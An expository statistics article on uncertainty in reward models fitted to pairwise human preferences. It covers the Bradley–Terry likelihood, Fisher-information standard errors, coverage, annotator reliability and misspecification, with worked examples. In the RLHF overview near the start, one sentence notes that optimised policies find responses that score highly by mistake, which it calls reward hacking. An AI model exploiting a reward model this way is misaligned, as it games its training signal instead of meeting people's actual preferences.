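# Uncertainty in reward models fitted to pairwise preferences

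## How a reward model is fitted, and what can be uncertain about it

A reward model is a function that scores the responses a language model gives to a prompt. Developers fit it to comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the output of 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The label records only that choice, without a score for either response or a reason.

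Comparisons of this kind are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adapting a pretrained language model to what people want from it. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations written by people. They then fit a reward model to comparisons, since people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high scores, and penalise it for moving far from its starting point. A reward model can also be used without further training in best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods select for high scores, so they also find responses that score highly by mistake, which is called reward hacking.

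A reward model is fitted to a sample of the possible comparisons. The three training sets in *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic test of uncertainty estimates for reward models, contain roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. Other prompts and annotators from the same pools would have produced a somewhat different reward model. Methods for measuring estimation error are meant to estimate the size of that difference.

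### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the logistic curve from assumptions about annotators. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases is drawn afresh for every comparison from a standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. A normal distribution gives a different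 model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Using the logistic curve therefore means making an assumption about how people disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the Bradley–Terry model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

The simplest reward model is linear, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the prompt and response and θ holds one weight per feature. The features often come from inside a language model. For LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, Liu, Shi and Sun give 4,096 of them. The reward difference is then θᵀz, where the feature difference z is φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). Let cᵢ be 1 if the annotator in comparison i preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. For independent comparisons the log-likelihood is

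L(θ) = Σᵢ [cᵢ log σ(θᵀzᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − σ(θᵀzᵢ))].

This is the log-likelihood of a logistic regression of c on z, and any logistic regression program can maximise it. At the maximum the gradient vanishes:

Σᵢ (cᵢ − σ(θᵀzᵢ)) zᵢ = 0.

Each term in that sum is one comparison's score contribution, which is the feature difference multiplied by the gap between the label and its fitted probability.

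The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses turns z into −z and must turn the probability p into 1 − p. With an intercept b, the two probabilities would be σ(b + θᵀz) and σ(b − θᵀz), which add up to 1 only if b is zero.

A simple reward model might have one feature, equal to 1 if the response cites a source and 0 if it does not. Comparisons in which both responses cite a source, or neither does, have z = 0 and do not affect the fitted weight. If annotators chose the response with a source in 70 of the 100 comparisons where only one response cited a source, the fitted weight is log(70/30), or about 0.85. Large reward models replace θᵀφ with a neural network and keep the same likelihood.

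### What comparisons cannot determine

Add to the reward any function C(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The reward difference becomes

[r(x, y) + C(x)] − [r(x, y′) + C(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′),

so every preference probability stays as it was. A model that scores two responses 2 and 1 and a model that scores them 102 and 101 both predict 73%, and no quantity of comparisons within prompts can decide between the two. Comparisons identify reward differences between responses to one prompt, and nothing else about the reward.

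The same holds in the linear model. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, takes the same value for both responses and cancels in the feature difference z, so the labels carry no information about its weight. If the model has no such features and the feature differences vary in every direction, the comparisons determine θ, and θᵀφ(x, y) looks like an absolute reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) computes confidence intervals for the reward of a single response on this basis. The choice of features sets the zero point of these intervals. Adding one prompt-only feature with an unknown weight leaves the fit to the labels unchanged but makes the interval for a single reward infinitely wide.

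An interval for an absolute reward needs an anchor. One option is to fix a reference response for each prompt and set its reward to zero. An interval for r(x, y) is then an interval for the difference from the reference, and it changes when the reference does. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses a softer anchor, adding a small penalty during fitting on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each comparison. This pulls the average reward of each pair towards zero.

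They needed an anchor for the scores because they combined several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose one network scores two responses 2 and 1, and a second network scores them 6 and 5. The difference is 1 in both networks, yet the standard deviation of each response's score across the networks is 2.8. A user who read that spread as uncertainty would conclude that the ensemble's scores were almost uninformative. *RewardUQ* gives the same warning and says that practitioners often overlook the centring step.

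### Leaderboards as a special case

Public leaderboards rank language models by having people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The scores here belong to the models, so the fit needs only one feature per model, an indicator equal to 1 if that model wrote the response and 0 otherwise. When model i is compared with model j, z has a 1 in place i, a −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, so θᵀz is θᵢ − θⱼ. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the classical form of the Bradley–Terry model. Because the scores no longer depend on the prompt, only one constant is free, and analysts remove it by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one model's score to zero.

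Reward modelling uses the same statistics as ranking models on a leaderboard, but with far fewer comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, N responses typically yield N/2 comparisons, because each response appears once. Fitting a separate score to each response would be useless, because a response that won its only comparison would receive an infinite score. All the information about a new response must come from features it shares with other responses, so the error in its score depends on how well the data cover those features.

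### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation that the estimate would have across repeated samples of the same size. In the cited-sources example, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.22 for the weight of 0.85. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.42 to 1.27.

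Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains its target. A nominal 95% interval with 80% coverage misses its target four times as often as it should. An analyst with one real dataset cannot observe coverage, because the true value is unknown, so researchers measure it on simulated data. Liu, Lu and Sun did this for a variant of the Bradley–Terry model in which annotators differ in how closely they follow the reward. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, their nominal 95% intervals for the parameters had average coverage of 0.958 with 200 comparisons, 0.948 with 400 and 0.952 with 600, and the average length fell from 2.55 to 1.26. They drew independent comparisons from the same model they then fitted, so the result confirms that the formula works when its assumptions hold but does not show how well it works with real annotators.

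### Estimation uncertainty and label noise

A predicted probability can be near 50% even when the average preference is known precisely. Suppose 10,000 people compare two responses and split evenly. The standard error of the estimated preference is half a percentage point, so the true share almost certainly lies between 49% and 51%, but the next vote is still about equally likely to go either way. This remaining variation is label noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, and it would persist even if the reward function were known exactly.

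Suppose four people compare another pair and split two against two. The estimate is again 50%, but an exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%. Even if four in five people preferred the first response, an even split would occur about 15% of the time. This is estimation, or epistemic, uncertainty, and more votes would reduce it.

The variance of the next label splits into the same two parts. If p is the unknown probability that the annotator prefers the first response, then

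Var(label) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where the averages run over the values of p that remain plausible after the data. The first term is label noise and the second is estimation uncertainty. Starting from a uniform prior on p, the four votes leave 0.214 for the first term and 0.036 for the second. After the 10,000 votes the second term is 0.000025. The total is 0.25 both times, as it must be for any binary label with a predicted probability of one half, so the prediction alone cannot show which situation one is in.

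Some published methods treat a small gap between two fitted rewards as a sign of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* notes that this gap concerns the preference and does not model uncertainty about the reward. A few reward models also output a variance for each response, but this variance, too, describes noise in the judgements. A larger variance moves the predicted preference probability closer to 50%, and the variance does not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

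### Which quantity gets the interval

Liu, Shi and Sun point out that an analyst may want an interval for a reward parameter, a win probability, a ranking or the value of a policy. The reward difference belongs on this list too, because most of the others depend on it.

An interval for a parameter is informative if the parameter is the weight on a feature with a clear meaning, such as "cites a source", but a single feature among 4,096 hidden ones rarely has a clear meaning.

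The variance of the estimated reward difference between two given responses is zᵀVz, where z is the difference between their feature vectors and V is the estimated variance matrix of the fitted weights. Both estimated rewards use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated even if the responses were written independently. Adding the variances of the two rewards ignores this correlation and can give a result that is too large or too small. For example, if two responses have identical features, their estimated difference is zero without error, but the sum of the variances is positive. Liu, Lu and Sun use this sum in their test of whether two answers differ, on the ground that two different language models wrote the answers independently. For answers that are not independent, they propose an upper bound, the square of the summed standard errors. This bound holds whether or not the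 answers are independent, but it is often wide.

A win probability is the logistic function of a reward difference. Because that function always increases, applying it to the ends of an interval for the reward difference gives an interval for the win probability. For a cited source, the interval from 0.42 to 1.27 becomes a win probability between 60% and 78%, with an estimate of 70%. *RewardUQ* instead subtracts the lowest plausible reward of one response from the highest plausible reward of the other, which again ignores the correlation and gives wider bounds.

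Ranks are whole numbers, so their confidence intervals need a different construction. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarises a procedure by Gao and colleagues for m competitors. The procedure computes an interval for the score of the competitor of interest and slightly more conservative intervals for the others. If n₁ of those other intervals lie entirely above the first one and n₂ lie entirely below it, the competitor's rank is between n₁ + 1 and m − n₂ with approximately the stated confidence. For example, if two of ten models are clearly better than the model of interest and three are clearly worse, the interval for its rank is 3 to 7.

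The value of a policy is its average reward over prompts and over the responses it generates. Adding a constant to all rewards for a given prompt shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so pairwise preferences support an interval for the difference in value between two policies on the same prompts. That interval must also allow for the finite number of prompts and responses in the evaluation.

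### The two assumptions behind the textbook formulas

The usual standard errors are valid if the comparisons are independent and the preference model is correct, meaning that some value of θ reproduces the true preference probabilities.

Preference data violate independence in several ways. An annotator who labels hundreds of comparisons applies the same tastes to all of them, whereas the derivation by Sun and colleagues assumes a new bias is drawn each time. One prompt or response may appear in several comparisons, so anything unusual about it affects them all. Developers also sometimes choose the next comparison based on earlier labels.

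The preference model can be wrong too. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. If annotators differ in their values or level of care, their pooled probabilities may fit no single reward function. The features may leave out something that annotators respond to. Some annotators may favour whichever response they see first, which a regression without an intercept cannot represent. In all these cases, the estimate generally still converges to some value, called the pseudo-true parameter, as comparisons accumulate. A standard error then describes the estimate's distance from that value.

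## Standard errors from the Fisher information

If the comparisons are independent and some value θ* of the weights gives the true preference probabilities, we can derive the variance of the fitted weights θ̂ from each comparison's contribution to the score.

### From score contributions to a variance

In comparison i, let pᵢ = σ(θ*ᵀzᵢ) be the true probability that the annotator prefers the first response. At θ* the score contribution is (cᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ. If the preference model is correct, the label cᵢ has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The score contribution then has mean zero and variance matrix pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ. The average of this matrix over the population of comparisons is the Fisher information of one comparison:

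I = E[p(1 − p)zzᵀ].

The same matrix describes the curvature of the log-likelihood. The slope of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the second derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood at θ* is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Where the curvature is strong, the log-likelihood drops quickly as the weights move away from the best fit, so fewer values fit the data well.

The fit makes the score contributions sum to zero. Expanding that sum around θ* gives

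0 ≈ Σᵢ (cᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ − nI(θ̂ − θ*),

and therefore

θ̂ − θ* ≈ I⁻¹ × (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ.

The estimation error is approximately an average of n independent terms with mean zero, multiplied by a constant matrix. By the central limit theorem the average is close to normal with variance I/n. The error then has variance I⁻¹(I/n)I⁻¹, which simplifies to I⁻¹/n:

√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, I⁻¹).

That simplification needs both assumptions. Independence lets the variances of the score contributions add without covariance terms. A correct preference model makes the variance of a score contribution equal to the curvature, so one I cancels the other.

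Since θ* is unknown, analysts plug in the fitted probabilities p̂ᵢ. The estimated variance matrix of the weights is

V = [Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ]⁻¹,

and the square roots of its diagonal are the model-based standard errors. In the cited-sources example, 100 comparisons with a fitted probability of 0.7 give information of 100 × 0.21 = 21. The standard error is 1/√21, or 0.22, as before. For two responses with feature difference z, the 95% interval for the reward difference is

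zᵀθ̂ ± 1.96√(zᵀVz).

### Which comparisons carry information

Liu, Shi and Sun conclude from the information formula that a comparison is informative if its feature difference is large and its outcome is not nearly certain. The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1 and 0.045 when they differ by 3. An annotator who picks the obviously better answer adds little information, because almost any plausible θ predicts that label.

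A larger feature difference z increases the information from a comparison, but it often also increases the reward difference, which reduces p(1 − p). With a single feature, the information z²p(1 − p) peaks at a reward difference of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A comparison with a difference of 0.5 has only 13% of the peak information, and one with a difference of 5 has 38%. With several features, z can also grow in directions that leave the reward difference unchanged, so the information increases without a fall in p(1 − p).

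Each comparison gives information only about the direction of its own z. Suppose every response that cites a source is also exactly 100 words longer than its rival. The labels then determine the combined effect of a source and 100 extra words but not their separate effects, so the information matrix has no inverse. If the length difference varies slightly, the inverse exists, but the standard errors of the two weights are very large. The estimated reward difference between a longer response with a source and a shorter one without can still be precise, because the training comparisons cover that direction. The quantity zᵀVz measures this coverage for any pair of responses.

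### Three equal responses

Take three responses A, B and C to one prompt, with equal rewards, and let annotators compare each pair 100 times. Give each response its own score and set the score of C to zero. Every comparison has p = 0.5, so each pair contributes 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information. A takes part in two pairs and so does B, and they share one. The information matrix for the scores of A and B, and its inverse, are

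[50, −25; −25, 50] and [0.0267, 0.0133; 0.0133, 0.0267],

with a semicolon between rows. The variance of A − B is 0.0267 + 0.0267 − 2 × 0.0133 = 0.0267, so its standard error is 0.163.

Another calculation confirms this. The direct comparisons of A and B alone give a variance of 1/25 = 0.04. The indirect route, A against C and C against B, gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Combining the two estimates with the weights that minimize the variance gives 1/(25 + 12.5) = 0.0267.

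An analyst who added the variances of A and B and forgot the covariance would get 0.0533, and a standard error of 0.231. The interval would be 41% too wide, and a nominal 95% interval would have coverage of about 99.4%. The direction of the mistake depends on the anchor, however. If the three scores must sum to zero, the covariance becomes negative:

| Anchor | Variance of A and of B | Covariance | Standard error of A − B | Standard error without the covariance |
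|---|---|---|---|---|
| C set to zero | 0.0267 | 0.0133 | 0.163 | 0.231 |
| Scores sum to zero | 0.0089 | −0.0044 | 0.163 | 0.133 |

Forgetting the covariance now makes the interval too narrow, with coverage of about 89%. The correct standard error is the same under both anchors.

### Scores for many items and for different prompts

On a leaderboard with many models, most pairs may never meet. The central limit argument above holds the number of parameters constant while comparisons accumulate, whereas a leaderboard gains a parameter with every new model. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, work out the errors for this case. In their setting there are m items, chance decides which pairs meet, and each chosen pair meets the same number of times. With scores that sum to zero, the error in item i's score is approximately

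(wins of i − expected wins of i) / Σ p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over the comparisons that involve item i. This is the error the item would have if all the other scores were known. Its standard error is 1/√(Σ p̂(1 − p̂)), so an item with 400 comparisons against equally good opponents has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1.

Earlier proofs of normality required either that every pair of items be compared or that each item be compared with a share of the others larger than about m^(−1/10), where m is the number of items. For 1,000 items, that share is one half. Gao and colleagues require only that the average number of opponents per item grow faster than (log m)^1.5, which is about 18 for 1,000 items. These are conditions on growth rates, so the numbers only indicate the scale. Much sparser data would be useless, because if the number of opponents stays below log m, the items split into groups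 with no comparisons between them, and scores in different groups cannot be related. The proof also assumes that the gap between the best and worst items' scores stays bounded as m grows.

The theory explains the table above. As m grows, the errors of any few centred scores become independent, so adding their variances becomes correct. If the analyst instead sets one item's score to zero, that item's error enters every other score and adds the same amount to all their variances and covariances. Gao and colleagues give formulas for both anchors. The approximation is rough for small m. When m items have equal scores and every pair is compared equally often, it overstates the variance of a difference by a factor of m/(m − 1), an excess of 50% for three items and 1% for a hundred.

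A single score per model hides differences between kinds of prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) give model i the score β₀ᵢ + xᵀβᵢ on a prompt with traits x, such as its length or topic. The difference between two models' scores is still a feature difference times a vector of weights, so the same logistic regression applies. Adding the same constant to every model's coefficients would leave these differences unchanged, so they make both sets of coefficients sum to zero across models and invert the Fisher information only within that constraint. The estimated variance of a difference on a given prompt is zᵀVz, where z is the feature difference and V is the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients. In practice, they estimate V by resampling the data.

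Avelar Menendez and colleagues warn against reading ranks off separate intervals for each model's score, because ranks depend on differences between scores. Placing one model among ten requires getting the signs of nine differences right at the same time. They therefore simulate the largest standardised error among the nine and widen all the intervals accordingly.

Their results show that score estimates become much less precise once scores depend on the prompt. They used votes on ten models from a public dataset of about 140,000 comparisons, and described each prompt with ten yes-or-no tags. For prompts with only the "problem solving" tag, eight of the ten models had 95% rank intervals that included first place, and the interval for Amazon Nova ran from 1 to 10. For prompts with only the "specificity" tag, however, the interval for Grok-4 contained only first place. Precision falls partly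 because there are more free parameters to estimate. Ten models have 9 free parameters with one score each, but 99 with an intercept and ten tag effects each.

In a smaller example with five models and prompt length as the only trait, the rank intervals widened as prompts grew longer. The estimated difference between two models and its standard error both eventually grow in proportion to length. No two models had statistically distinguishable length effects, so for extremely long prompts every rank interval covers all five ranks.

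### When the sample is not large

Asymptotic normality describes a limit and guarantees nothing at a particular number of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound for finite samples. They assume a linear reward on d features, a correct Bradley–Terry model, and known limits on the size of the features and weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

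√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀS(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/n), where S = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The values of θ* that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is long in directions where the feature differences vary little. If S has an inverse, the ellipsoid gives an interval for any reward difference zᵀθ*:

zᵀθ̂ ± C√((d + log(1/δ))/n) × √(zᵀS⁻¹z).

Zhu and colleagues' error bound has the same form as the asymptotic interval, but its matrix S lacks the weights p(1 − p). The constant C has to compensate for their absence, so it must be large enough for the least informative labels that the limits on features and model weights permit. Because the paper leaves C unspecified, an analyst can see from the bound how the error shrinks as n grows but must work out C to compute an interval.

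The d in the bound arises because the ellipsoid covers the reward differences of all possible pairs of responses at once, while the asymptotic interval covers one pair that the analyst named in advance. Asymptotic theory can also provide simultaneous coverage, but the intervals widen by a similar amount. The multiplier 1.96 becomes the square root of a chi-squared quantile with d degrees of freedom, which is 2.45 for 2 features and about 46 for 2,048. Simultaneous coverage matters when a system searches many responses for the highest score, because the pair of interest then depends on the estimation errors.

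A small sample may also have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that this can happen even when the Fisher information has an inverse. Suppose annotators prefer the response with a source 95% of the time and the dataset has only ten such comparisons. The information is 10 × 0.0475 = 0.475, so the formula gives a standard error of 1.45. But with probability 60% all ten labels favour the source, and the likelihood then keeps rising as the weight on having a source grows, which statisticians call separation. A penalty on large weights makes the estimate finite, but Li and Xu note that its size then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty.

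For a given list of comparisons, they derive a number of repetitions above which a unique finite fit exists with high probability. They also split the estimation error into the linear term derived above, a bias and a small remainder. The bias makes strong preferences look stronger. With one feature it is approximately (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)), which is 0.01 in the cited-sources example, against a standard error of 0.22. The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error only as 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible if there are few features. This may not hold for large reward models, which have thousands of features.

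### Estimating the reliability of annotators

The Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators alike. Liu, Lu and Sun let their reliability depend on traits such as age, education and experience with language models. For an annotator with traits u, the probability of preferring the first response is

σ(s(u) × θᵀz), where s(u) = ψ₀(u) + γᵀψ(u).

If every annotator has a reliability s of 1, the model reduces to the ordinary one. An annotator with a reliability of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative reliability tends to choose the worse response. The term ψ₀ has no unknown coefficient, so it fixes the scale. Without it, doubling γ and halving θ would leave every probability unchanged.

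Because θ and γ multiply each other, the log-likelihood may have several peaks. Liu, Lu and Sun alternate between small improvements to θ and small improvements to γ. They prove that the resulting estimate has the same limiting distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate if the starting values are close enough to the truth and the two sets of parameters do not interact too strongly.

Estimating γ costs precision. The Fisher information now has four blocks: one for θ, one for γ and two for their interaction. The variance of θ̂ is 1/n times the inverse of

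I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

The subtracted part is the information about θ that is lost because a change in γ could have the same effect on the choice probabilities. Suppose two groups of annotators each label 50 of the 100 comparisons in the cited-sources example, and both choose the response with the source 70% of the time. If both groups are known to have a reliability of 1, the standard error of the weight is 0.22. If the analyst must estimate the second group's reliability, that group's labels could reflect either a different weight or a different reliability, so they no longer help to estimate the weight. The information about the weight falls from 21 to 10.5, and its standard error rises to 0.31. With several features, the second group's labels would still help to estimate how large the weights are relative to one another.

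Liu, Lu and Sun checked the corrected variance on simulated data with three reward features and two reliability coefficients. The good average coverage for the parameters does not extend fully to the rewards of single responses. Across four combinations of prompt and response, the nominal 95% intervals had this coverage:

| Comparisons | Coverage for the parameters | Coverage for single rewards |
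|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.958 | 0.917 to 0.943 |
| 400 | 0.948 | 0.922 to 0.923 |
| 600 | 0.952 | 0.949 to 0.953 |

Simulation noise is too small to explain a coverage of 0.92, since the reported errors of these figures are at most 0.007. The intervals for single rewards reached their nominal level only with several hundred comparisons, even though the model was correct, the comparisons were independent and there were only five parameters. The simulated annotators were also unusual in that half of them tended to prefer the worse response, because their reliability had the same sign as a standard normal variable.

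Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to PRISM on a much larger scale, with 42,306 comparisons from the first turns of the conversations and 2,048 features from OPT-1.3b, an open language model. Their intervals for the reliability coefficients are very narrow. The coefficient is 0.283 for annotators aged 55 to 64 (interval 0.277 to 0.289), 0.053 for men (0.050 to 0.057) and 0.009 for fluent speakers of English (0.004 to 0.014). Liu, Lu and Sun interpret such effects as statistically significant evidence that annotators differ in reliability.

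The interval widths are hard to reconcile with the information formula. For a yes-or-no trait, each comparison adds p(1 − p)(θᵀz)² to the information about the coefficient, at most a quarter of the squared reward difference. The interval for men implies a standard error of about 0.0018 and total information of about 310,000. Even if men had made all 42,306 comparisons, each would have to add more than 7 units on average, which requires typical reward differences above 5. The two pairs of answers that Liu, Lu and Sun print, for other prompts, have estimated reward differences of 0.02 and 1.55. Unless the differences in PRISM are far larger, the intervals are several times too narrow. The formula also ignores dependence among comparisons by the same annotator, which could make the true uncertainty larger still.

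### An interval for the difference between two answers

Liu, Lu and Sun also used the fitted reward model to compare two language models, zephyr-7b-beta and dolly-v2-7b, on 805 prompts. For each prompt they computed an interval for the difference in reward between the two answers and counted a tie if it included zero. With φ₀ and φ₁ as the feature vectors of the answers, their equation (9) takes the variance to be

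φ₀ᵀVφ₀ + φ₁ᵀVφ₁.

The sum omits the covariance that arises because both scores use the same θ̂. The correct variance is

(φ₀ − φ₁)ᵀV(φ₀ − φ₁) = φ₀ᵀVφ₀ + φ₁ᵀVφ₁ − 2φ₀ᵀVφ₁.

Equation (9) therefore makes the interval too wide if φ₀ᵀVφ₁ is positive and too narrow if it is negative. The correct variance can never exceed twice the sum in equation (9), so in large samples the coverage of a nominal 95% interval cannot fall below about 83%. However, the interval can be too wide by any factor, because the correct variance can be close to zero while the sum is large.

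The intervals seem more likely to be too wide than too narrow here. Two answers to the same prompt usually share many features, and whatever they share cancels in the difference between their rewards but not in equation (9). Comparisons also provide little information about the weights on shared features, so the variance of each single reward can be large for reasons unrelated to which answer is better. The two published intervals fit this explanation, though two examples cannot prove it. The interval for two film reviews runs from −1.138 to 1.183, and the interval for two cocktail recipes runs from 0.384 to 2.708. Their widths, 2.321 and 2.324, are almost the same for quite different texts, as one would expect if a component common to all answers dominated the variance.

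Overly wide intervals turn wins and losses into ties. With ties counted as half a win, zephyr-7b-beta had a win rate of 50.373%, so its wins exceeded its losses by only 6 out of 805 prompts. Liu, Lu and Sun present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not as a verdict on the two models. Their simulations could not have exposed the problem, because they measured coverage for parameters and single rewards but not for reward differences. The correct formula needs no further data, since it uses the same V with the feature difference in place of the two separate feature vectors.

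## What the fit estimates when the preference model is wrong

The standard errors from the Fisher information measure how far the fitted weights θ̂ lie from a value θ* that reproduces the true preference probabilities. Often no such value exists, and the fit usually converges to a pseudo-true parameter. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, traces the theory of such fits to Huber in 1967 and the detailed methods of inference to White in 1982.

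### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Let p be the true probability that annotators prefer the first of two responses, and q the model's probability. Over many labels, p gives a higher log-likelihood than q by an average per label of

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The average log-likelihood gap per label between the true probability p and the model's probability q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 it is 0.082, so after 100 labels the log-likelihood of the true probability exceeds the model's by 8.2 on average. Overconfidence increases the divergence sharply. If p is 0.8, the divergence is 0.083 for a model probability of 0.61 and 0.43 for one of 0.99, though both are wrong by 19 percentage points.

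The part of the expected log-likelihood that involves only p does not change with θ. Maximising the likelihood on ever more data therefore amounts to minimising the average divergence, and the pseudo-true parameter is

θ† = the value of θ that minimises E[D(p‖σ(θᵀz))],

where the average runs over the comparisons that developers collect. At the minimum the derivative vanishes:

E[(p − σ(θ†ᵀz))z] = 0.

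The model's errors, weighted by the feature differences, average to zero, but the error on any single pair may be nonzero. If the preference model is correct, θ† equals θ*.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that a Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preference probabilities if and only if each response y to a prompt x can be given a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds of preferring y to y′ are h(x, y)/h(x, y′). The reward is then log h. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. At any other odds, no Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences, even if everyone agrees that A is best and C is worst.

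Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the true preference probabilities don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual training loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. Fitting the model therefore projects the true probabilities onto the Bradley–Terry family, and pairs that nobody compares don't affect the result.

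In a simulation of comparisons among 16 items, one set of preference probabilities followed a Bradley–Terry model. The other did not, but was constructed so that its projection onto the model had the same scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to that shared target in both cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error was 0.10 when the model was correct and 0.07 when it was wrong. The average error in the win probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct and 6.6 when it was wrong. Most of the 6.6-point error would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

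### The target depends on which pairs people compare

Take a reward model with one feature. The true win probability is 0.7 when the feature difference z is 1 and 0.8 when it is 3. A weight of 0.85 fits the first probability exactly, and a weight of 0.46 fits the second. No weight fits both, so the result depends on the mix of comparisons:

| Share of comparisons with z = 1 | Pseudo-true weight | Predicted win probability at z = 1 (true value 0.70) | Predicted win probability at z = 3 (true value 0.80) |
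|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

If two teams each collect 10,000 comparisons from the same annotators, one with the first mix and the other with the last, they will get weights near 0.70 and 0.47, with standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.01. Their confidence intervals will be far from overlapping, even though neither team has made a statistical mistake. The choice of pairs affects only the precision of the estimate when the model is correct, but when the model is wrong, it also changes the value being estimated. If developers pick new pairs in response to earlier labels, that value changes during data collection.

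Even the order of the responses can depend on the mix of comparisons. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO the reward of a response is proportional to how much the policy has raised its log-probability, so a policy with few parameters can express few reward functions. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has one parameter, and near its starting point it can express only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0).

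If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is α = −0.43, which correctly ranks the second response first. If 90% of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and 5% are for each other pair, the best fit is α = 0.60, which ranks the second response last. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with sufficiently unequal counts, the trained policy earns less reward than the one it started from, even if there is unlimited data and no labelling error beyond Bradley–Terry noise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and likewise finds that the distributions of chosen and rejected responses determine which policy DPO converges to.

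The effect is harder to isolate in real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues fitted a separate linear reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using the same features from an open language model, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy was 82% for the model trained on UltraFeedback and 74% to 78% for the others. They attribute the gap to how well each dataset covers the test comparisons and how large the reward differences are. But the datasets also have different annotators and instructions, so some of the gap may reflect different preferences.

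### Ways for the model to be wrong

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates failures of the preference model from failures of the reward model. In the first case, preferences are not a logistic function of any reward difference. In the second, they are, but the chosen features or network cannot express the reward.

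A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent intransitive preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting model gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two probabilities exactly but predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

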